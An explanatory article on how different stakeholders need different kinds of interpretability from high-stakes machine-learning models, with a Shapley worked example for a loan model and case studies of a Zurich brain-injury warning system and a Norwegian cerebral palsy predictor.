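# How engineers, validators, managers and users disagree about interpretability in high-stakes machine learning

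## Who asks for interpretability, and what each group needs it for

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a given person can understand a model for a given purpose. These models learn rules from past data instead of following rules that people wrote, and a large model contains far more internal numbers than anyone could read. Not understanding a model hardly matters for a film recommendation, but it matters a great deal when a doctor, pilot, loan officer or welfare caseworker acts on the output, because people have to catch the mistakes and answer for them.

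The definition includes a person and a purpose because both vary within a single project. The people who build, check, approve and use a model usually all say they want it to be interpretable, but a chart that satisfies one of them may not help the others.

### Five questions about one loan model

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay. The model's input variables, called features, are the applicant's income, existing debt and about twenty other variables. A loan officer sees the estimate and decides whether to lend. This makes the model a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them.

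The engineers who built the model want to know whether it is learning from errors in the data. Suppose one bank branch typed a zero whenever an applicant declined to state an income. The model may then associate a zero with whatever that branch's customers happened to do, and an engineer will find the fault only by examining individual features and applications. Validators, who work inside the bank or for a regulator but are independent of the builders, check the model before or during use. They want to know whether its assumptions hold and for which applicants its predictions become unreliable.

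The manager who approves the model will probably never look at its code, but needs to be able to answer for it to the board, the bank's supervisor and, after a bad year of lending, perhaps a reporter. The loan officer is the end user, the person who acts on the output, and needs to know whether to follow it for a particular applicant. The applicant is an affected person, someone the decision is about, and asks why the bank refused and often what would change the decision.

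*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on designing explanations in explainable AI (XAI), sorts people in much the same way, into developers, validators, operators and subjects. In its scheme, developers need technically accurate, fine-grained explanations, validators need structured ones that align with regulatory standards, and subjects need ones plain enough to help them seek redress. The paper has no separate group for managers, although in a bank a manager has to approve the model before anyone can use it.

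### Reading a model directly, or explaining it afterwards

Before any of these questions come up, the bank can choose an inherently interpretable model, one whose form a person can read. One example is a short decision tree, which might rate an applicant as high risk if their debt exceeds half their yearly income and they missed a payment last year. Another is an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, so one curve per feature shows how the model uses it. Both become harder to read as they grow. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors, cites the view that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once. A tree with four hundred branches is too large for anyone to read in practice, even though it is readable in principle.

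The bank can instead choose a more complex model, perhaps because it predicts better, and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Three methods come up often. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the features that would have changed the output. LIME alters one applicant's data slightly many times, runs the model on each altered version and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the features. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of a prediction or of the model's behaviour.

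An explanation can also be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for instance that debt matters more than income. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the decision to refuse one applicant. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while customers need local ones.

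### A Shapley calculation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in a 2024 survey, British financial firms used SHAP and feature importance more than any other explanation methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

Strip the loan model down to two features. With no features known, the predicted default risk is 0.20, the average over all applicants. With only this applicant's income known it is 0.30, with only the debt known it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.60. Two features allow two orders:

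| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.15 and debt gets 0.25. The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between the average applicant's 0.20 and this applicant's 0.60.

From a starting risk of 0.20, income alone raises the risk by 0.10 and debt alone raises it by 0.20, which accounts for 0.30 of the total increase. The remaining 0.10 appears only when this income and this debt occur together, and the averaging gives half of it to each feature. The two final numbers therefore don't show that there was a joint effect. A loan officer may not care about that, but an engineer looking for an error might, and so might a validator.

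An applicant needs to know how much debt to pay off before applying again, which a share of 0.25 for debt does not show. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a counterfactual, such as telling a customer that the bank would have granted the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

Real models raise two further difficulties. Twenty features have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so software has to use shortcuts or estimates. Somebody also has to decide what "not known" means for a model that requires every input, and different choices are one reason attribution methods can contradict each other on the same case.

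An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it fits what a domain expert already believes. A loan officer who sees "high debt" at the top of a list of reasons will probably accept it whether or not debt drove the estimate, because high debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. The officer has no way to check whether the model relied on debt. A validator needs faithfulness, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list two relevant limits of explanation techniques. There is no generally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness, and misleading explanations can look plausible.

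### Official bodies define the two words in opposite ways

"Explainability", a near-synonym of "interpretability", broadly means how far someone can account for a model's outputs to a person. Official bodies try to distinguish the two terms but have not agreed on how.

In their Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, meaning its inner workings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards body's risk framework, reverses the two, using "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. They also quote US bank regulators' definition of explainability, "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs",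 which is closer to NIST's.

The choice between these definitions can determine whether a model passes a review. Suppose a supervisor tells the invented bank to show that its neural network is interpretable. The bank will probably fail under the institute's definition, which requires it to trace how inputs become outputs inside the network. A decent post hoc explanation might satisfy NIST's definition, which requires the bank to tell the loan officer why the model made this prediction and what it means for the loan.

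The disagreement does not look close to being settled. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), but the White House's stated instruction for the revision concerns references to misinformation, diversity policy and climate change. ISO (2025), the international standards body, used both "explainability" and "interpretability" in the title of a technical specification on methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives.

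Bringing the groups together does not produce a single definition either. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop with 33 participants from five countries: 15 in machine-learning development, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers. The organisers mixed the professions in groups of five or six and asked for a consensus definition of explainability. The groups produced several definitions, including one about checking that a model satisfies its intended purpose and another about people and models making better decisions together than either could alone. All the definitions included some notion of context, stakeholders, a goal and a digestible summary. A policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it was about exposing a model's insides with no clear objective.

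That objection seems right, and it suggests that acceptance criteria would be more useful than better definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a supervisor's verdict on whether a model is explainable will often be "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and on who is assessing. An acceptance criterion makes that threshold explicit by stating a test that an explanation or model must pass before anyone approves it. For the loan officer, the test might require officers who see the explanation to predict correctly, in nine cases out of ten, whether a given change in debt would alter the recommendation. People can disagree about whether nine is the right number and still be able to tell whether the model passed.

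### Job titles, or knowledge and goals?

Whoever writes such a test has to decide whom it is for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this by role. It defines six roles and applies them to several scenarios, including a loan application. Its vocabulary adds a third usage to the two above. Explainability and transparency are properties of the system. Explainability covers the reasons for its outputs, and transparency covers its inner workings and training data. Interpretability belongs to the person, and is the degree to which they gain and can use that information.

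| Role in Tomsett and colleagues | Who that is for a loan | What they are after | What helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or a software firm, and its developers | Better performance | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff | Correct inputs, useful information to pass on | Explanations; sometimes transparency |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Good decisions | Explanations |
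| Decision-subject | The applicant | A reason, and a way to challenge or change the result | Explanations; sometimes transparency |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records went into training | Privacy, knowing how their data affects others | Transparency |
| Examiner | Regulator or ombudsman | Compliance, safety, reconstruction of past decisions | Explanations and transparency |

A loan officer's role depends on how much discretion the officer has. Tomsett and colleagues classify customer-facing staff as operators only, because people higher up set the rule that turns a risk score into a yes or no, and the officer just passes on the result. In the invented bank, the officer has discretion and is therefore both operator and executor. Only officers with discretion have to decide whether to follow the system's output in a particular case, and you can't tell from the job title which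 officers those are.

The model also helps expose conflicts that a bank cannot resolve by presenting explanations more clearly. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender worries that applicants who know this will game the system. An examiner investigating an old refusal needs the explanation the system would have given at the time, which is expensive to preserve if the lender keeps updating the system.

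*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that role labels don't separate what a person knows from what they need. The "consumer" of a medical model can be a doctor or a patient, who need quite different explanations. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer while knowing much less about machine learning. Someone who stays in one role for years will also need different things as they become familiar with the model.

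Their alternative describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks and training), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Each type can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. An applicant who has never heard of a neural network may know a great deal about redlining, the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and will find an explanation that leaves out such history incomplete. Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Next are seven shorter-term objectives, such as debugging a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision. At the bottom are concrete tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A single task can serve several objectives. For example, spotting discriminatory behaviour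 can help the applicant contest a refusal and help the officer decide how much weight to give the score.

To test the scheme, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of them reading each paper. Debugging or improving a model and justifying an action came up in 21 papers each, with some papers counted under both. Contesting a decision came up in 7, and understanding how one's data is used in 6. These counts are some evidence of which needs researchers had focused on. They are weaker evidence that the scheme would help a bank with design, because the same people created the categories, chose the papers and applied the codes.

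Interviews provide better evidence on this point. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals and compiled a "Stakeholder Playbook" of what people in each role wanted explained. All but two had worked in more than one role. Lawyers, procurement staff and policymakers all wanted much the same analysis of a system's biases, assumptions and limits. Only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or felt they needed better ones, and some did not care how the system worked. Many wanted to try out inputs for themselves and to have a trusted engineer to ask. Several had to explain the system to somebody else, such as a commander, and one said, "I don't like using something that I can't explain."

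The sample is small and leans towards military and intelligence systems, so the findings apply only loosely to a bank. Still, they are evidence against designing a separate screen for each job title, as in an IBM demonstration described by Hoffman and colleagues, which has different loan views for the customer, loan officer and data scientist. One good document on the model's limits might serve three departments, though the loan officer might get more from having someone to call with questions.

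Job titles still matter to a bank, though, because a person's role determines which decision they must make and whether they can block approval. A validator who used to be a loan officer can use an explanation meant for loan officers, but still has to judge the model as a validator.

### Interviews in 2020 and a survey in 2026

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) examines how interpretability works inside companies. The researchers interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport, software and other fields, 17 of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. They found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and the interviews averaged 52 minutes.

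Three roles emerged from the transcripts. Builders make the model and fit it into the company's systems. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for what is wrong with it. Consumers use the output. Interpretability came up at every stage, even before a model existed. A data engineer at a large bank described explaining to a model risk officer why the team needed the model, whom it would affect and why it would not introduce bias. Some builders wrote a "white paper" with auditors to explain each feature and why using it posed no legal risk.

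Once they had a prototype, builders examined single cases as well as overall patterns, so it seems too simple to say that local explanations are for customers. Many had tried LIME and SHAP and felt uneasy about both. One called LIME "highly volatile", with results that changed from run to run, and was only somewhat happier with SHAP. In healthcare, a doctor told a data scientist that a ranking of 200 features was useless. The doctor always looked at the same five things and wanted to see those alongside the prediction.

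Two interviewees from finance said that sales representatives badly wanted to know why loans were refused, and one added that the representatives were often more curious than the customers. The representatives wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them get a refused application approved. These end users therefore have a sixth question, how to change the model's decision, which a validator at the same bank might reasonably prefer to leave unanswered.

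Hong and colleagues concluded that people in an organisation negotiate interpretability among themselves, and that it builds trust between colleagues as much as trust in the model. One participant had gained more freedom to choose models by gradually earning the trust of internal audit, compliance and fair-lending staff. The finding is persuasive as a description of builders' work, but the evidence about what breakers and consumers wanted comes mostly from builders, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The study also predates the spread of generative AI through companies.

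For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026, and ran a focus group with 20 of the end users. Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns for all three groups when using AI tools, and all three rated nearly every form of transparency as important. But builders cared more than end users about understanding how a system works, while end users cared more about whether they could believe the output.

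The groups disagreed about how well current transparency practices reflected their needs. Among end users, 28% said "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits, were known to 29% of end users and 73% of builders. Smith and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of who has power over design. That may be so, but they measured whether people believed a feature was available, and a user who has never opened the settings page may not know about one that exists.

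The survey covers transparency in general-purpose AI tools, which is a wider subject than the interpretability of a credit model. Its end users are not loan officers with a professional duty to get a decision right, and it has no group that corresponds to validators or managers. It adds to the 2020 interviews a caution about how to question people. If a bank asked its staff whether the loan model should be accurate, private and transparent, it would very likely find agreement, but it would learn little about whether any of them could use the explanation on the screen.

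The survey also supports Suresh and colleagues' point about roles, because the same people wanted different things when the task changed. Each participant picked the three transparency features they would find most useful in a given situation. The share of end users who chose a statement of what the system should not be used for was 12% for a low-stakes question and 44% for a question about their health.

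## A brain-injury warning system in Zurich: developers and clinicians want different things

Patients who survive a burst brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery, can lose blood supply to part of the brain days later. Doctors call this delayed cerebral ischaemia (DCI). *A Longitudinal Model for a Dynamic Risk Score* (Willms, Inauen and colleagues, 2024) reports that DCI affects up to a third of these patients and doubles their risk of a poor outcome. Doctors often miss its onset even in conscious patients. With unconscious patients, they depend entirely on scans and monitoring equipment.

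A team at the University Hospital Zurich built a decision-support system to predict delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) within the next 48 hours. It was meant for a 12-bed neurological intensive care unit that treats about 1,200 patients a year. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design work from October 2020 to December 2021. Developers and clinicians agreed at the start that the system should be explainable, but it became clear only with a prototype that they meant different things by this.

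### Two models and a heat map

The system averages the scores of two models. The static model uses what doctors know at admission: the patient's age, four existing conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and five grading scales for the severity of the bleed. The dynamic model uses repeated laboratory measurements, including white blood cell count and creatinine (a marker of kidney function), so its score changes during the stay. On the prototype screen, an example patient had a static score of 0.91 and a dynamic score of 0.72, which gave a combined score of about 0.8.

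The developers trained the models on data from 143 patients, 48% of whom had developed DCI. In cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of its training, the combined model had an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops DCI than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Each model consists of too many decision trees for anyone to read. To explain the scores, the developers used Shapley values, the same averages that split the loan applicant's risk between income and debt. A bar chart showed how far each admission feature raised or lowered the static score. A heat map showed the same for the laboratory values over time. Each value had its own row, colored pink where it raised the risk score and blue where it lowered it. Clinicians could zoom in, pick a moment and see the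 raw measurements.

### What the doctors wanted to know

Bienefeld and colleagues first surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, about 89% of those invited. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians' intention to use the system averaged 6.4, its expected usefulness 5.3, and its expected ease of use 4.2. The clinicians had watched a video about the system but did not yet have a prototype to try, so their answers reflect goodwill more than satisfaction.

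A focus group of three clinicians and three developers followed. One senior doctor said that when the score rose, clinicians had to be able to tell within minutes whether the result made sense and whether to order an emergency scan, because these patients can deteriorate very quickly. The researchers then held 11 interviews, four about explanation in general and seven in which clinicians thought aloud while using the prototype.

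The developers believed that clinicians "must be able to understand what the model is doing". A senior doctor said the overall score and the bar chart made sense, but had no use for the heat map: "I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what staff had done on an earlier day when the score was high, whether they had ordered a scan, and whether the patient had developed DCI. The doctor also wanted to know whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull.

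The developers wanted to show how the model had arrived at a score of 0.8, an aim Bienefeld and colleagues call model interpretability. The clinicians wanted clinical plausibility, meaning that the score fitted everything else they knew about the patient. If it did, they could trust it without knowing how the model had produced it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, recommends measuring an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility.

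The two groups also trusted different evidence. The developers relied on the data, since the model had picked out the most relevant factors. The clinicians called its predictions "only one piece of the puzzle", and one pointed out that the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient". After admission, the models received only laboratory values, not examination findings such as a patient's loss of movement in an arm, which may indicate serious trouble. A junior doctor suggested letting staff enter such findings. Clinicians in a Norwegian infant study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), similarly wanted to compare what the model detected with their own observations.

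The developers and clinicians also disagreed about what machine learning is for. The developers hoped to find "unknown patterns in the data to learn something new", while the clinicians said they would trust the system only if it relied on established medical evidence. The junior doctor was reassured to see two familiar grading scales, BNI and Hunt & Hess, among the reasons for a high score. But a high white blood cell count was also raising the score, and the doctor knew of no link between white cells and DCI and wondered whether this was a random correlation. A senior doctor was bothered that creatinine kept appearing on the screen, because the doctor knew of nothing in the literature to support it. But the doctor added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker and "the potential for learning would be huge".

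Bienefeld and colleagues do not describe the groups agreeing on an acceptance criterion before building the display. The focus group could have supplied one: a doctor should be able to decide within two minutes whether a raised score justifies an emergency scan. The heat map would probably have failed that test, and the team would have found out before building all its interactive features.

### Why a "what if" display could mislead

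Bienefeld and colleagues warn against a "what if" display for this system, though they see its appeal. Such a display would let a doctor change an input and see how the score changes, which seems like a natural way to answer the mannitol question. But a doctor might lower the creatinine value on the screen, see the score fall, and conclude that treating the patient's kidneys would protect the brain. The model can't support that conclusion, because it learned only which values tend to occur together with DCI.

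Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose inflammation after the bleed raises both the white cell count and the risk of DCI. Of 100 patients with a high count, 40 develop DCI, compared with 20 of 100 with a normal count. A model trained on these patients gives risks of 0.40 and 0.20 respectively. If a doctor enters a normal count for a patient whose count is high, the score halves. Now suppose a drug lowers the count to normal without reducing the inflammation. The score still halves, but 40 of 100 such patients will still develop DCI. The 0.20 is a good estimate for patients whose count is normal without the drug, so it doesn't predict the drug's effect.

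Something similar happens with the steroid dexamethasone, a real treatment that raises the white cell count. *Corticosteroid-Dependent Leukocytosis Masks the Predictive Potential of White Blood Cells* reports that a higher count on day seven was associated with DCI in aneurysm patients who did not receive the drug, but that every association between the count and DCI disappeared in those who did. Doctors do not prescribe dexamethasone at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a model trained on untreated patients could easily make a wrong prediction from a high count in a treated one.

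In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of "what if" question. In causal inference, a researcher chooses a treatment and estimates how it changes the outcome. In a counterfactual explanation, a program starts from a different prediction and searches for the inputs that would have produced it. The Zurich system could answer only the second kind, which is about the model. It could show which laboratory values would have given a low score, but not whether mannitol would lower a patient's risk.

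Bienefeld and colleagues recommend causal models as a remedy. These would be harder to build, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Researchers therefore estimate average effects over groups, as Shmueli and colleagues explain. Even with a good causal model, the doctor might learn only what mannitol does for patients broadly like this one.

Counterfactuals are safer for the loan applicant. Paying off debt can change the bank's decision because the decision depends on the score, whereas DCI depends on what is happening in the brain. Even so, people can infer too much from counterfactuals. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a certain income would have secured the loan. She will naturally assume that a higher income would also secure it, and that small changes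 in her other circumstances won't matter. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false.

Some clinicians read treatment advice into these displays. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart-care professionals a table of hypothetical laboratory values that would have changed a model's prediction of worsening heart failure. Six said it could help them work out treatment steps. The researchers meant the table to show model-generated scenarios, and conclude that such tables need careful limits before anyone uses them to choose a therapy.

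### Were the doctors right about the white blood cells?

The junior doctor's suspicion was statistically reasonable. The developers had about 60 candidate features and only 143 patients, so some features would look useful by chance.

In this case, though, a study published in 2010 had already linked rising white cell counts to DCI. Willms and colleagues, who include three members of the original Zurich team, cite it. More recently, *The value of white blood cell count and platelet count* (Postma, Labib and colleagues, 2025) covers 660 patients in Amsterdam, of whom 178 developed DCI. The white cell count at admission averaged 14.3 billion per litre in patients who developed DCI and 12.7 billion in the others. It predicted DCI with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the modified Fisher scale and 0.51 for the WFNS grade, both established scales.

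An AUC of 0.60 is still poor, and its margin of error overlaps with those of the two scales. Postma and colleagues do not think any of these measures is good enough for clinical use, and they list several earlier studies in which white cell count had no predictive value. The link is probably real but weak. A doctor who ignored the count would lose little useful information, but it would be a bigger mistake to dismiss the whole system because the count appeared on the screen.

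Willms and colleagues analysed 218 Zurich patients and found a clear association between DCI and the BNI scale, but no significant association for two other familiar features, Hunt & Hess and the WFNS grade. The junior doctor had found BNI and Hunt & Hess equally reassuring. A sample of 218 can miss a modest effect, so this result does not rule out Hunt & Hess as a predictor, but a feature can look right to a doctor and still contribute little to the prediction.

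The evidence on creatinine is thinner. *Early Serum Creatinine Levels after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Predict Functional Neurological Outcome* (Lampmann, Hadjiathanasiou and colleagues, 2022) found that among 369 patients, those with higher early creatinine more often had a poor outcome six months later. This finding is about recovery in general, not DCI specifically, so the senior doctor's doubt about DCI was fair.

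An implausible feature is therefore a good reason to check the literature and the data rather than reject a model outright. Waiting for a prediction to look plausible can also lose time. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis alarm whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared because clinicians did not trust earlier alerts.

The system's most serious weakness may be that the developers lined up the training data by the moment DCI began, which nobody on a ward can know in advance. Neither the heat map nor a plausible list of reasons would have revealed this. Willms and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the models scored each patient every hour from admission. The combined model's AUC for predicting DCI in the next 48 hours was only 0.63, and the static model did worse than guessing before about day four. When the alarm threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the hours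 before a DCI, only 8% to 17% of the hours above the threshold were followed by one, depending on the stage of the illness. Willms and colleagues advise clinicians to rely on the dynamic model until about day five and on the combined score after that.

Validators ask when a model can be relied on, but Bienefeld and colleagues had interviewed only developers and clinicians. The 2024 version of the system kept both the bar chart and the heat map. Its developers still had to test it on other hospitals' patients and on live data from the ward.

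### Other clinicians like Shapley charts

The Zurich findings come from one hospital and one system. The developers' views come from four people: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. The paper's total of 112 participants combines 95 survey responses, six focus group members and 11 interviews, so anyone who took part in two stages would be counted twice. There is more evidence for the clinicians' views, but only seven clinicians commented on the prototype in detail.

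Studies elsewhere seem to contradict the finding that Shapley values did not help. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of explanation with ten doctors in Pavia, Italy. The models predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each doctor reviewed ten real cases and saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that approximated the model's reasoning for each patient, and a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network is an inherently interpretable model that represents how the features depend on one another.

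SHAP was the overall favourite, and the inherently interpretable model got the lowest ratings for both clarity and usefulness. Infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP in 72% of their answers, while emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff already use. Haas and colleagues found an even clearer preference in Germany, where 12 of 15 participants ranked SHAP first.

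These results can be reconciled with those from Zurich because the chart Haas and colleagues used was much closer to the Zurich bar chart, which the senior doctor accepted, than to the heat map. It was a single bar chart of seven laboratory values at one moment, and two experienced cardiologists had checked that the example was clinically plausible. Ten participants remarked that the chart matched their own judgement. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports a similar pattern with LIME, whose explanations raised clinicians' trust particularly when the key features agreed with what they already knew. Regulators who took part showed little interest in why a model had reached a particular decision and mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use the explanations safely.

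Explaining a result in clinical terms may help more than improving the chart. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result plus SHAP.

However, acceptance is good only when the advice is right. The doctors in Pavia agreed with the model in 86% of their reviews, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The doctors must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. The three doctors who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often, in 70% to 80% of cases.

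Some of this agreement may be less alarming than it looks. "Wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. Each doctor also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust. The doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't show whether SHAP, one of the other displays or the prediction alone persuaded them. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that future studies record each doctor's decision before and after every explanation. A hospital could use the same procedure as an acceptance test, and count how often an explanation helps doctors reject a wrong prediction.

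## Predicting cerebral palsy in Norway: finding out what clinicians need by watching them

A team in Trondheim, Norway, began by asking clinicians what explanations they needed, whereas the developers in Zurich learned what doctors wanted only after building an elaborate display. Asking didn't work, so the Trondheim team showed the clinicians a prediction with no explanation and used their questions to decide what to build next. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, written by Tor Sporsem and three colleagues for a software engineering conference in April 2026, follows the project for 18 months, from the finished model to tests in a hospital clinic.

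The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disability that results from injury to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it when a child is between one and two, but treatment works better if it starts earlier, while the brain is most adaptable. Hospitals therefore screen infants after a complicated pregnancy or birth. Nine out of ten infants in the Norwegian programme do not have cerebral palsy, so an early answer would also spare many families a long wait.

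At about three months, healthy infants make small, constantly varying movements that specialists call fidgety. In the General Movement Assessment, a trained clinician watches a video of the infant and checks whether they are missing. Few people have this skill, and in Norway most of them work in large hospitals, so families may have to travel far. The skill is also hard to put into words. One clinician described it as "this gut feeling, this suspicion, from observing the child".

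### A risk score for every five seconds

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was built from videos of 557 infants at 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the US. Software locates 19 points on the infant's body, such as the nose, elbows and knees, which turns the video into a moving stick figure. It then cuts the recording into five-second windows. Seventy versions of a neural network use the points' positions, speeds and distances from one another to estimate the infant's risk from each window. The median of the 70 estimates is the window's risk, and the median across all windows is the infant's overall risk.

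Groos and colleagues tested the model on 139 infants held out from training, 21 of whom had cerebral palsy. The model identified 15 of the 21 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 118. Specialists using the General Movement Assessment did about as well, identifying 14 of 20 and wrongly flagging 13 of 115. The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The researchers did not investigate which movements the model relied on.

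### Asking first, then watching

The team that turned the model into an application consisted of a software developer, a data scientist, two researchers in explainable AI and a product owner who was founding a company to sell it. They expected clinicians to want a technical explanation of how the model worked. To find out which kind, they asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system.

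The clinicians couldn't say what they needed, even when shown mock-ups. They had little experience of AI and were focused on real patients. A laboratory comparison of several explanations would have cost too much, so the team decided to try the system in the clinic and note which questions came up.

The system did not have the approval that European rules require for medical devices, but the team could test it as research because the hospital's research budget and the Norwegian Research Council were funding the project. In June 2024, after discussing the ethics with the team, the head of the clinic agreed to tests on ten infants, and the team recruited nine. So that the unapproved system would affect care as little as possible, the team could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's further treatment. The clinicians therefore always formed their own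 opinion before seeing the prediction.

Three clinicians took part. Sporsem spent 73 hours observing in the clinic, wearing scrubs to blend in, and asked the clinicians about their reactions as they worked. The researchers also interviewed developers eight times and observed ten of their meetings.

### From a bare number to a graph

The model predicted a 1% risk for infant 1. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, so they shrugged and said it was good to agree with the machine, which taught the developers nothing about explanations.

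Infant 2 also scored 1%, but the clinicians had seen slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a cerebral palsy specialist, had already decided to call the child back in three months as a precaution. The score troubled her because the machine "isn't worried at all", and she asked to see what the model had seen in the video, to find out whether they were thinking alike. The developers concluded that she wanted to compare the model's assessment with her own and did not need to know how it worked.

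The team spent three days watching clinicians work to find out how they compared judgements with one another. During one examination, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video, but her two colleagues did not. She replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen and saying very little, until they agreed with her. The developers guessed that the application could support this routine by showing clinicians which part of the video to replay.

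By the time infant 3 arrived, they had built a graph of the risk in each five-second window. The clinicians were confident that this infant was healthy, and Hanne wondered why the total risk was 8% rather than 0% or 1%. The graph was low for most of the video but rose above the model's 35% cut-off at the end, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds. They noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot, and explained that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. Hanne said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees."

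For infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the clinicians again studied the graph and broadly agreed with the model. The only real disagreement was over infant 8. The clinicians thought the risk was low, but the model put it at 76%, with most windows above the cut-off. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely. Showing the prediction after the treatment decision therefore limited its influence on care but did not remove it.

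The developers were surprised that a plain graph was enough. Several said in interviews that they felt responsible for the model's predictions, wanted to know what patterns it had found, and had assumed clinicians would want to know too.

### The model could not see the clenched fist

The graph showed Hanne where the predicted risk was high, but not why. The model tracks the wrists and ankles but no points on the hands or feet, so it can't have detected the clenched fist. Something else in those 30 seconds must have raised the predicted risk. Groos and colleagues list finger and toe movements as something a later version could add.

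If the application used the published formula, the total is a median of the window scores, and the last 30 seconds don't explain the 8% either. A three-minute video contains 36 five-second windows laid end to end. The last six could have scored 40% or 95% without changing the total, because a median depends only on the middle of the ranking. The total was 8% because half the windows throughout the video scored at least that much.

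Hanne's second look was still useful, because she checked a suspicious part of the video and made a sound clinical judgement about it. But she could easily have concluded that the model had detected the fist too. Sporsem and colleagues warn of this "illusion of understanding". Clinicians who think the model reasons as they do may give its predictions too much weight, and when a prediction differs from their own judgement, they may assume that they missed something, as Hanne first did with infant 8.

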